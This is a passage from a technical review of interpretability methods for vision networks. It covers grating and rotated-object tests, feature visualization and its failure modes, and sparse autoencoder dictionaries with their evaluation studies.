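1. Run a million photographs through the network and record all of a layer's activations at one random position in each.
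2. Use a statistical method to reduce these activations to a small number of directions.
3. Synthesize a series of images that reproduce the activations at points along each direction, and have a person decide what changes from one image to the next.

They first tested the method on 28 artificial filters with known differences in stripe width, angle, and phase (the positions of light and dark). Of the four statistical methods they tried, only independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the activations vary independently of one another, found all three properties. Principal component analysis, which requires the directions to be at right angles, missed the angle of the stripes. The other two methods found none of the properties.

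Independent component analysis also found every property that Dey and colleagues expected in the first two layers of InceptionV1, including the three stripe properties and four colour contrasts, such as green against purple. But they took their expectations from earlier researchers, who had sorted the units by hand. Dey and colleagues acknowledged that people are more likely to notice a change they are looking for, and that no numerical score can show whether an interpretation is right. They did not test deeper layers, where nobody had a clear list of properties to expect. The method can suggest what to vary, but someone still has to name the property and test it with new stimuli.

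### Gratings in vision transformers

In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) recently returned to the oldest of these stimuli, gratings. They showed them to several families of vision transformer, including DINOv2, DINOv3, an open version of CLIP, and MAE, which learns by filling in missing parts of images. The gratings had 36 orientations, four phases and five stripe widths, making 720 in all.

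Activations in a transformer can be negative, and each unit has one at every patch, so the usual measures need changes. Lima and colleagues also had to adjust theirs for negative values. Mohan and colleagues averaged each unit's activation over all patches, then took the root mean square of its responses to the four phases, which resembles the motion energy calculation. Finally, they picked the stripe width at which the unit was most selective and applied the vector measure that Mazurek and colleagues recommended.

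Picking the best of five widths can make an unselective unit look selective. Mohan and colleagues allowed for this by shuffling the orientation labels many times and picking the best width again after each shuffle. They counted a unit as selective only if fewer than 5 percent of the shuffled scores were as high as the real one.

Most of Mohan and colleagues' results concern features from sparse autoencoders, not single units. Selective features were most common in the early layers, and their tuning curves typically had half widths between 15 and 40 degrees, as in V1. Mohan and colleagues also followed individual units of the open CLIP model through training. The early and middle layers gained selective units compared with an untrained network, and the deep layers lost them.

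They also measured whether gratings with similar orientations produced similar activations across a whole layer. In most models, this correspondence strengthened and then weakened with depth. It lasted until about 60 percent of the way through the DINO models and was still strengthening in the last layer of MAE. In AIMv2, which learns by predicting its input piece by piece, it collapsed after the first tenth of the layers. A linear probe could recover orientation almost perfectly from every layer, so the layers with weak correspondence still contained orientation, but it was no longer the main way their activations differed between gratings.

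The number of selective features is harder to interpret. Mohan and colleagues subtract each feature's lowest response before calculating selectivity, so a feature that varies between 100 and 101 gets the same score as one that varies between 0 and 1. Since a network has no noise, even this slight dependence on orientation can pass the shuffling test. Combining the phases also hides whether a feature depends on the position of the stripes, so the experiment cannot distinguish the equivalents of simple and complex cells. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that gratings do not show how the models process orientation in photographs.

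Other studies measure a whole model's performance, which is weaker evidence about its units. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) compares models with human vision, using striped patches that vary in contrast, size and stripe width. Bahador (2025), in *Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases*, trained a vision transformer to predict the angles of drawn lines. The errors were smallest for horizontal lines, and Bahador compared this to a similar bias in people. But Bahador converted angles from 0 to 360 degrees to a scale from −1 to 1, which put horizontal lines, at 180 degrees, in the middle. A model whose predictions fell near the middle of the scale when the angle was hard to determine would also make small errors there, even if none of its units responded most strongly to horizontal lines.

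### Turning objects instead of stripes

Computer-rendered objects allow similar control over more complex properties. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues, 2024) looks in AlexNet for a response pattern found in one face-selective area of the macaque brain. Neurons there respond differently to a face seen from the front and from the side, but similarly to its left and right profiles. Farzmahdi and colleagues rendered 25 objects in each of nine categories and turned each object from one profile to the other in steps of 22.5 degrees.

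For each layer, researchers tabulated how much the activations differed between every pair of views, then correlated the table with a copy in which left and right were swapped. For faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals, the correlation was below 0.1 in the convolutional layers and above 0.6 from the sixth layer onwards, where each unit receives input from the whole picture. An untrained AlexNet showed no such jump.

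Farzmahdi and colleagues explained the jump in two steps. Training on symmetrical objects makes the last convolutional layer respond to a mirrored picture with a mirrored pattern of activations. Adding up the activations over all positions then removes the difference between left and right. They tested the second step by replacing the sixth layer with a plain average over positions. The correlations stayed very similar, so the sixth layer's particular weights were not needed for the effect. Several other convolutional networks showed the same pattern, but a vision transformer did not.

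## What does feature visualization show about a unit, and where does it mislead?

An experimenter who draws curves or rotates chairs has already guessed what a unit might respond to. Feature visualization, or activation maximization, needs no such guess. A computer searches for an image that maximizes the unit's activation, much as Walker and Sinz did with their digital twins, and a person looks at the result. The search is for

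x* = argmax [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where a(x) is the unit's activation for image x, R(x) is a penalty for images that the experimenter considers unrealistic, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The computer again uses gradient ascent, repeating the step

x ← x + η · ∂(a − λR)/∂x

The derivative gives how a small change in each pixel would alter the score, and η is the step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that this method generally finds only a local maximum, an image whose score no small change would raise. A different starting image can therefore lead to a different picture.

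The activation a(x) can be a unit's value at one image position, its total over all positions, or the projection of activations onto a direction. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) mostly used the total. To visualize a class such as "goldfish", they maximized the network's raw score for the class rather than its probability, because the easiest way to raise the probability is often to lower the other classes' scores.

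### Why the unconstrained answer looks like noise

Without a penalty, the search usually ends in fine speckle that activates the unit strongly but shows a person almost nothing. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert don't fully understand why, but they trace part of the problem to layers that move their filters more than one pixel at a time.

Suppose a filter is three pixels wide, has a weight of 1 everywhere, and moves two pixels at a time along a row of seven. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each count twice in the total and the others once, so the derivative of the total with respect to the pixels is (1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1). Each optimization step therefore brightens pixels 3 and 5 twice as much as their neighbours, and thin stripes build up even though the filter only measures brightness. In a deep network, several such layers add similar patterns.

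The speckle also seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with barely visible changes that greatly alter a network's output. If so, the unit really does respond to the speckle, but this reveals little about how it responds to photographs.

### What each remedy assumes

A common way to reduce noise is to penalize total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The optimizer then maximizes the activation minus λ times the total variation. Suppose a row with one edge (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) gives an activation of 3, and a row of fine stripes (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) gives 6. The total variation is 1 for the edge and 5 for the stripes. If λ is 0.5, the stripes score 3.5 and the edge scores 2.5. If λ is 1, the stripes score 1 and the edge scores 2. So the unit looks like a stripe detector or an edge detector depending on the λ that the experimenter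 chose. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect, and both methods suppress real edges and textures along with the noise.

Random transformations suppress speckle that depends on exact pixel positions. Before each step, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. But this favours images that activate the unit even when shifted and rotated, so the final image is poor evidence that the unit tolerates shifts and rotations in general. *SALVE* (2025) still combines random transformations with a total-variation penalty.

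Researchers can also restrict the search to images from a generator, as Ponce and colleagues did with monkeys. This gives the most lifelike pictures, but makes it hard to tell which details come from the unit and which from the generator. For example, Wang and Ponce's two generators could give very different pictures for the same recording site.

A single image may also show only one of the things a unit responds to. A diversity term addresses this by generating several images at once and scoring them higher if their textures differ. For one unit in InceptionV1, the ordinary search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The diverse images included some without eyes and one with edges that curved the other way, which suggested that the unit mostly responds to fur. Photographs broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. For another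 unit, the diverse images showed cats, foxes and cars, so that unit appears to be polysemantic. However, the diversity term can itself add unrelated details, and *Feature Visualization* gives eyes as one example.

These methods work less well on large recent networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that visualizations of a vision transformer contained far more fine detail than photographs, and that adding more transformations did not help. Their method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves of light and dark. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its light and dark bands fall:

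x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves to make an image. MACO fixes the magnitudes r at their average over the photographs in ImageNet and searches only over the phases φ, so the fine waves can't become stronger than in an average photograph. Fel and colleagues chose this constraint because people recognize objects mainly from phase.

Fel and colleagues made pictures for 500 classes and showed them to six other classifiers. When the pictures came from a ResNet, the classifiers recognized 82 to 97 percent of those made with MACO, compared with 20 to 64 percent of those made with the older method. But in a test on a vision transformer, removing MACO's random crops and noise raised the class score from about 5 to almost 12 and made the pictures less like photographs. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic picture may not be a good explanation,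 and that showing a cue the network uses may require an image unlike any photograph.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports a much worse result for MACO. The ResNet-50 used to make MACO's class pictures assigned only 29 percent of them to the intended class. An image can raise the score for "goldfish" while raising the score for another class even more. The two studies used different ResNets and image sizes, which may explain much of the disagreement and suggests that the results depend heavily on such choices.

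Instead of maximizing activation, VITAL adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of a set of reference photographs. The ResNet-50 assigned 99.9 percent of the resulting pictures to the right class. For a unit inside the network, however, the references are the image patches that activate it most, so the picture can include whatever those patches happen to share, such as grass behind animals. Görgün and colleagues reduce this risk by giving more weight to activations that contribute to the unit's response.

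No remedy is neutral. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the search finds the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)), so the penalty R(x) acts as an assumption about which images are likely. The most probable image can also be very unlike a typical one. In white noise centred on mid-grey, for example, the most probable image is plain grey, but practically every sample is speckled.

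Zhou and colleagues therefore draw many samples instead of searching for one best image. They start from a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into realistic images in small steps, and weight each image x by exp(βa(x)), where a(x) is the feature's activation. If β is 1, raising the activation by 2 makes an image about 7.4 times as likely. On 100 features of a DINOv3 model, their images scored higher than MACO's on automated measures of image quality at similar activations. They concede that a preference for natural images can still hide evidence that doesn't look natural.

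### One sufficient input

A successful visualization shows that a particular image is enough to make the unit respond strongly. It can also help separate what causes the response from what merely accompanies the cause. For example, the synthesized images for unit 379 show curves without the clocks that appear in many of its exemplars.

Feature visualization does not establish that a unit needs everything in the picture, or how the unit responds to ordinary images. For example, dogs moderately activate ResNet-50's "snow and skiing" unit, but a picture of the unit's peak response may not contain any. A picture also does not show which changes would leave the unit's response largely the same. A separate search can find an image that suppresses the unit, but that image also shows only one extreme of the unit's response.

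Even when several searches succeed, the image with the strongest response may not be the clearest. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied feature visualization to a model of brain responses and found that, for a face-selective area, the image with the clearest face did not have the highest predicted activation. The paper recommends inspecting the results of several searches, which makes the pictures easier to recognize but lets a person's expectations influence which one represents the area.

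Walker and Sinz's MEIs were tested more strictly than any of these pictures, because the neuron had played no part in the search and could have failed to respond. In an artificial network, the only evidence that the picture is right is usually the activation of the unit that guided the search. That activation cannot count as a test, because the search changed the image to increase it. A test needs evidence other than what the search optimized, such as the OpenAI team's drawings of curves or activations elsewhere in the network.

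### Does the network process the picture like a photograph?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, used activations in the earlier layers for such a test. If a visualization of the class "cat" explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same units in those layers as photographs of cats do. The team tested class units in the last layer of InceptionV1, because the training labels specify what those units should detect, and made ten visualizations for each of ten randomly chosen classes.

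For every layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two images, which is high if the same units are relatively active in both. They then put the results on a common scale:

score = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis is the correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same class, r_same is the correlation between photographs within a class, and r_diff is the correlation between photographs from different classes. If these are 0.35, 0.5 and 0.3, the score is 0.25, which means r_vis is a quarter of the way from r_diff to r_same.

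The scores were close to zero through the first two thirds of the network, meaning that a visualization of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza was. They rose only in the last third. Differences in the earliest layers might not matter, since a drawing of a cat also differs from a photograph in its edges and colours. But the low scores continued into layers where researchers had described units for parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should activate those units.

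This is strong evidence against treating the pictures as typical cats, but weaker evidence that they show the wrong cause. The correlation includes every unit in a layer, even those with little influence on the "cat" unit. A picture could contain the right ears and whiskers but differ from photographs in everything else. The test also covered only one network and one older visualization method. Geirhos and colleagues call the test necessary but not sufficient. They also showed that someone with access to a network can make a unit's visualization unrelated to its normal behavior.

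*Feature Accentuation* (2024) introduces a different kind of search that can pass a version of the test. It starts with a photograph and penalizes changes to the photograph's activations in an early layer. The altered images were, on average, more similar to photographs of their class than those photographs were to one another. However, the method can also add things that were not in the photograph. When it maximized the "school bus" score of a photograph of an iguana, parts of a bus appeared, although the original photograph had strongly suppressed that score. A viewer could wrongly conclude that the network had found something bus-like in the iguana.

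### What can the extremes predict?

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a perfect visualization would let someone predict a unit's activation for a new image. They assumed that the person knows which images give the unit's highest and lowest activations, and knows both activations exactly.

The difficulty can be seen in two units that each take two pixels as input, with brightness from 0 to 1. Unit A's activation is the brightness of the left pixel, and unit B's is 1 minus the brightness of the right pixel.

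| Image (left, right) | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The image (1, 0) gives both units their highest activation, and (0, 1) gives both their lowest. Someone who saw only those two images could not tell which pixel mattered or predict the response to (1, 1). Requiring all images to have equal contrast would solve the problem for these linear units, but not for a deep network.

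Guessing that a new image's activation is midway between the unit's highest and lowest activations gives an error of at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no method that uses the two extremes can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer about whether the activation is closer to the highest or the lowest. Such guarantees are possible if the activation never changes or is a straight-line function of a single number. They can also be possible if the person knows a low enough limit on how fast the activation can change. For units as sensitive to tiny changes as the OpenAI team's curve detectors, such a limit would probably be too high to help.

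The proof shows that misleading units can exist, not that they are common in trained networks, and people predict some responses from visualizations better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that simpler units may be easier to interpret. Across 84 units, people scored higher when the first steps of the search changed direction less, but the correlation between change of direction and score was modest (−0.36), and another measure of simplicity was not significantly related to scores.

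The proof also assumes that a person sees only the two extremes, but exemplars, tuning curves and weaker activations all provide more information. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always combining them with other evidence.

### Searching for what a unit tolerates

Searching for very different images that still activate the unit can provide more information. Ding and colleagues did this for mouse neurons, but their search needed the derivatives of a digital twin. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) introduced Stretch-and-Squeeze, a method that needs only recorded responses.

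This method starts from a reference image, usually one that strongly activates the unit. Like Ponce and colleagues' method, it combines an image generator with an evolutionary search. The search tries to move the image as far as possible from the reference while keeping the unit's activation close to its original value. Suppose image A is at distance 100 with a 10 percent drop in activation, B is at 250 with a 30 percent drop, and C is at 200 with a 40 percent drop. C ranks below B because B is better on both measures. A and B rank equally because each is better on one.

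Tausani and colleagues tested 77 class units in a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes. The images they found had an average pixel distance of 271 from the reference, which is more than the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. An all-black image and an all-white one are 388 apart. The units' activations fell by an average of 34 percent. Rotations, shifts and changes of size produced smaller pixel distances, but the most extreme of them reduced the activations much more.

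A fall of a third is too large to call the response "nearly the same", so these images show the outer range of what a unit still responds to more than a strict invariance. Reversing the two goals shows which changes suppress the response. Images at an average distance of only 72 reduced the activations by 111 percent, to below zero.

The search can also measure distance in a chosen layer's activations instead of in pixels. For a "cup" unit, maximizing distance in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Maximizing it in a middle layer mainly changed texture and colour, and maximizing it in a deep layer changed the viewpoint or the number of cups. A single best image would not have shown that the unit tolerates these changes.

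The best images also gave too favourable an impression of the network. People identified them about as accurately as photographs but had more trouble with the images that Stretch-and-Squeeze produced, especially those from deeper layers. The trend was the opposite for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, where images from the deep layer were the easiest of the three kinds to identify.

The generator still limits what the search can find. Tausani and colleagues noticed that even the images for the ordinary ResNet-50 lacked the fine speckle typical of such networks, probably because the generator is biased toward natural-looking images. They have not yet tried the method in an animal, but they got similar results when they measured distance with only a small fraction of a layer's units, as an experimenter using electrodes would have to do.

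## Do sparse dictionaries give better features to interpret than single neurons?

Feature visualization is usually applied to a single unit. If the unit is polysemantic, even the best picture of it shows a mixture of features. An alternative is to visualize the directions in a sparse dictionary, which is the list of directions that a sparse autoencoder learns.

### From sparse coding to superposition

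The method began with pixels. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of patterns that could describe small patches of natural photographs with as few patterns per patch as possible. They wrote each patch I as a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ and searched for the patterns and weights aᵢ that minimized

‖I − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The function S penalizes weights that are not close to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search produced small areas of stripes at particular angles, much like the receptive fields of simple cells in V1, although it used no recordings from neurons. Principal component analysis, which does not require sparsity, gives patterns that spread across the whole image patch. The fixed filters in Wu and colleagues' models of V1 came from sparse coding.

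Interpretability researchers apply the same idea to the activations inside a network. Their main reason is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). It holds that a layer can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. The activation vector for an image is then

x = Σ aⱼfⱼ

where the fⱼ are the feature directions and most of the aⱼ are zero for any given image. If there are more directions than units, they cannot all be at right angles, so features interfere with one another. In a large layer the interference can be small. Two random directions in a layer of 100 units typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in size, which does little harm if only a few features are active at once. If the hypothesis is right, polysemantic units are to be expected, because each unit contributes to many directions.

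### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions from a large collection of activations. In the common TopK version, it computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

After subtracting a learned offset b_pre from the activation vector x, the encoder W_enc gives every dictionary entry a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. Each column of the decoder W_dec is one entry's direction. The decoder multiplies the directions of the k remaining entries by their scores and adds them up to produce the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the weights to make x̂ close to x.

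The two invented units that responded to cats, cars and horses can serve as an example. Suppose b_pre is zero and the dictionary has three entries, with directions (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). The encoder uses the same directions, and k is 1:

| Picture | x | Scores of the three entries | z | x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (3, 0) | 3, 2.1, 0 | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Car | (3, 3) | 3, 4.2, 3 | (0, 4.2, 0) | (3, 3) |
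| Horse | (0, 3) | 0, 2.1, 3 | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 3) |

Each unit responds to two kinds of picture, but each dictionary entry is active for only one. The example also has two weaknesses that real dictionaries share. If a photograph contains both a cat and a horse and their activations add up, x is (3, 3), and the SAE activates the car entry. If k is 2, a dictionary with only the cat and horse entries reconstructs all three pictures perfectly, including the car. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the dictionary has found the right features.

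Other versions enforce sparsity differently. A ReLU SAE sets negative scores to zero and penalizes large ones. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active entries across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry. A Matryoshka SAE trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

### Comparing directions with units

Klindt and colleagues compared 256 units in an early layer of a ResNet-50 with 256 directions in the same layer. They scored each by the average similarity of the five images that activated it most. They found the directions by K-means, which groups images with similar activations and uses the centre of each group as a direction. These directions scored higher than the units. A sparse autoencoder also beat the units but did worse than K-means, so the result is better evidence for looking beyond single units than for sparse autoencoders in particular.

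They found the same advantage in brain data. In responses from 449 sites in monkey inferotemporal cortex to 1,379 images, the K-means directions included ones for faces, keyboard keys and round objects. The directions also scored higher than single neurons in a dataset of 159 neurons from a face-selective area, where Higgins and colleagues had concluded that individual neurons encode separate, interpretable properties. In human brain scans, directions found in one person matched another person's responses better than single measurement points did.

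Two things weaken the comparison. K-means groups images that produce similar activations in a layer, which is close to what the score measures. Klindt and colleagues also found that directions beat units even in untrained networks, so some of the advantage must come from the images and the network's design, not from training.

Gorton provides more specific evidence by using a sparse dictionary to find curve detectors that fill gaps left by InceptionV1's units. The OpenAI team had already measured those gaps, so there was reason to expect the features Gorton was checking for. The dictionary also split some polysemantic units into simpler features.

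For vision transformers, Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, trained TopK SAEs on every layer of three models. People who did not know which was which rated the SAE features as more interpretable than units in every layer. The researchers also tested how well small sets of features could account for a model's decisions. They kept the features that mattered most for an image's class, replaced the rest with their median values, and measured how much of the class score survived. On a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over sets of different sizes, the results were:

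| Model | Units | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on class labels | 61 | 94 |
| DINOv2 | 43 | 85 |
| CLIP | 32 | 82 |

Randomly chosen sets of units and of features both scored between 25 and 30, so the difference appears only when the researchers choose the most important ones. But few SAE features are active for any one image, so a small set can hold nearly all the information about it. The result shows that dictionaries give shorter explanations, whether or not each feature has a clear meaning.

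Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, compared features with WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns that also organizes the classes of ImageNet. For each feature, they listed the classes that activate it and found the smallest WordNet category containing them all. The feature's coverage is the share of classes in that category that activate it, so a feature that is active for three of a category's four classes scores 0.75.

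Across all 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 of the 491,520 SAE features (about 0.1%) had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of an equal number of random directions and none of the original units. A feature that is active for only one class automatically scores 1, so the more convincing cases are the 90 features in one late layer that each completely covered a category of several classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. DINOv2 was trained without captions or labels, but the SAEs were trained on its activations for ImageNet photographs, which people had collected by category.

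### Editing a feature

A feature can match a category without affecting what the network does. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) tests for an effect by changing one feature and observing the output. The method encodes the activations of each image patch, changes the chosen entry of z, and decodes the result. It also adds back the original reconstruction error, x − x̂, because the SAE's imperfect reconstruction could otherwise change the output by itself.

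Because the error cancels, the whole procedure reduces to

x′ = x + (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ

where dᵢ is the feature's direction in the decoder and z′ᵢ is its new value. Lowering a feature from 5 to 0 subtracts 5dᵢ from the patch's activations and leaves everything at right angles to dᵢ as it was.

In one example, a classifier built on CLIP identified a blue jay in a photograph. The patches on the bird's wing activated a feature whose exemplars showed blue feathers. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed that feature, the classifier instead predicted Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue feathers. In DINOv2, they also suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch of a beach photograph. A classifier that labels each patch then labeled the sandy areas "earth, ground" or "water", and its labels elsewhere hardly changed.

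These are specific predictions that could have failed, so they are better evidence than exemplars alone. However, the evidence is a set of chosen examples, with no measure of how often such edits work. The equation also allows the same kind of edit along any direction, including a single unit or a random one. Showing that the dictionary provides better features to edit would require comparing its edits with those.

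Stevens and colleagues also draw a conclusion from a feature they did not find. One CLIP feature responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 feature also responds to the Brazilian pictures, but in ImageNet it responds most strongly to lamps. They conclude that CLIP's captions taught it about countries in a way that images alone did not. That may be right, but DINOv2 could still contain a feature that is missing from one dictionary of 24,576 entries.

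### Dictionaries that change between runs

Training a dictionary twice often gives two different lists of features, although the lists should match if they contain the features that the network really uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs from different random starting weights on the same activations of a language model. With a dictionary of 131,000 entries, only about 30 percent were shared between runs. Someone who characterizes a feature from one run may therefore be unable to find it in the next.

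In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel, Lubana and colleagues reported the same instability in large vision models and proposed a remedy. They require each dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activations:

dᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ, where every wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1

If each dictionary entry must be an average of activations from real images, it cannot end up in a region of activation space that no image produces. A relaxed version allows small departures from the average to keep the reconstruction accurate. Dictionaries trained this way are much more consistent from one run to the next.

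Researchers can build on one another's descriptions only if dictionaries are stable, but stability is not evidence that the features are right. A dictionary filled with the same random numbers every time would be perfectly stable. The team therefore also made test images by pasting separate objects together and checked whether each kind of object had its own dictionary entry.

### How well do random directions do?

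In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them. They gave each SAE the correct number of dictionary entries and the correct sparsity.

When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations. The BatchTopK dictionary had a close match for only 3 of the 3,200 directions. When some directions were much more common than others, which is more realistic, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other three recovered between 7 and 9 percent. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance and mainly recovered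 the most common directions. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations well and still miss a rare feature.

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three partly random versions. In the first, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned. In the second, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. In the third, the encoder stayed random.

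The interpretability test had a language model describe each feature from the passages that activated it most. A second copy of the language model then used the description to judge which of 100 passages activated the feature, where guessing would score 0.5. The partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. Their respective scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for recognizing a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 and 0.72 for changing one fact in the studied model's output without changing others.

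All these scores come from language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, with some tests repeated on Llama-3-8B. In the only comparison on a vision model, Korznikov and colleagues judged by eye the images that activated features of CLIP and of random dictionaries. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 had clearer themes, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

The 0.87 is also less damaging than it looks, because a direction can still learn a lot while keeping a cosine of 0.8 with its random start. If r is the random starting direction and g is a useful direction at right angles to it, then 0.8r + 0.6g satisfies the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with g. In a layer with 2,304 units, as in this experiment, almost any useful direction is nearly at right angles to a random start. The encoder in that version, which determines which inputs activate each feature, was also trained without restriction.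 When the encoder was random, only about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

A stricter limit made less difference than this objection might suggest. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, the learned part of a direction can have a length of at most 0.31. The concept score still reached 0.64 and the editing score 0.68, compared with 0.72 for each in the fully trained dictionary. So training improves these scores, but a dictionary can score fairly well even when training changes its directions only a little. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

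### Annotated pictures as a stricter test

Vision researchers can change one property of a picture and check whether the right feature responds. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2. It uses bird photographs that people had annotated with 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, and everyday scenes annotated with 80 kinds of object.

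They first looked for the SAE features that best predicted each annotation, treating each feature as either on or off. They allowed up to three features per annotation because SAEs often split one concept among several features. A "striped belly", for example, might need one feature for stripes and another for the belly. In larger dictionaries, a general feature can also stay off for cases that more specialized features cover. A hypothetical "dog" feature might stay off for corgis because corgis have their own feature.

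An image generator then made edited copies of the pictures, which changed a bird's breast from plain to spotted, say, or removed an umbrella from a street. Klotz and colleagues used about 2,900 pairs of bird pictures and 2,500 pairs of scenes. Their score is

score = Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the share of pairs in which the features matched to the added attribute switch on, minus the share in which they switch off. Δ_rem is the same calculation for the attribute that was removed. Suppose the first features switch on in 50 percent of pairs and off in 10 percent, and the second switch on in 10 percent and off in 40. The score is then 0.4 − (−0.3), or 0.7. The maximum is 2 for birds, and 1 for scenes, where the edits only remove objects.

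This score was well above zero for trained SAEs and close to zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations. The match with the annotations also clearly separated trained SAEs from these baselines. Older measures did not reliably do so. One, which scores a feature by how similar the images that activate it are, was nearly the same for trained and untrained SAEs. Another, which measures whether images that are neighbours in the original activations remain neighbours in the SAE's activations, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

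The dictionaries still missed much of what the models had encoded. Linear probes trained on the same activations predicted the annotations considerably better than the SAE features did. This supports the caution about DINOv2 and Brazil, since a model can encode information that its dictionary does not isolate.

A larger dictionary could also give worse features. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's activations for birds, the match with the annotations improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 entries, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. The decline was milder for DINOv2. When there are more entries to choose from, some will match an annotation for the wrong reason. In one dictionary, the feature matched to "sports ball" had four tennis pictures as its strongest exemplars, and one of them had no visible ball. Removing the ball from a picture would show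 whether the feature depends on it.

Features matched to unedited attributes should have stayed the same, but the edits also switched them on or off in 21 percent of cases for birds and 12 percent for scenes. Klotz and colleagues call these rates low, though the bird rate is about one case in five. The image generator may have caused some of these changes, since in a blind recheck people rejected about 11 percent of the bird edits that had passed an automatic filter.

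These results do not contradict those of Korznikov and colleagues, because an untrained SAE is a much easier baseline to beat than a partly trained one. It is not yet clear whether the edited pictures would also distinguish a trained dictionary from one held close to random directions. Klotz and colleagues did not compare SAE features with single units either. Their test also depends on human categories, so a feature that nobody annotated cannot score well, however well defined it is.

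### Scores that disagree

If several measures of interpretability capture the same thing, dictionaries that do well on one should do well on the others. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this by comparing the usual measures, including reconstruction accuracy, sparsity and the similarity between dictionary entries, across 27 dictionaries. There was one dictionary for each combination of three kinds of SAE, three vision models and three sets of photographs.

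They also adapted the automated interpretability score used for language models. One model captions the parts of each image, and another uses the captions to explain a feature and predict its activations. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In a check with 16 people, it had a correlation of 0.62 with a score based on people's predictions, but the check covered only two features and 14 usable images, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

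Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and none of them involved the automated score. Two of the three correlations were in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. For example, sparser dictionaries tended to have more similar entries, although in theory SAE features should be both sparse and distinct. Reconstruction was consistently good, explaining 89 to 99 percent of the variance, while the average automated score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

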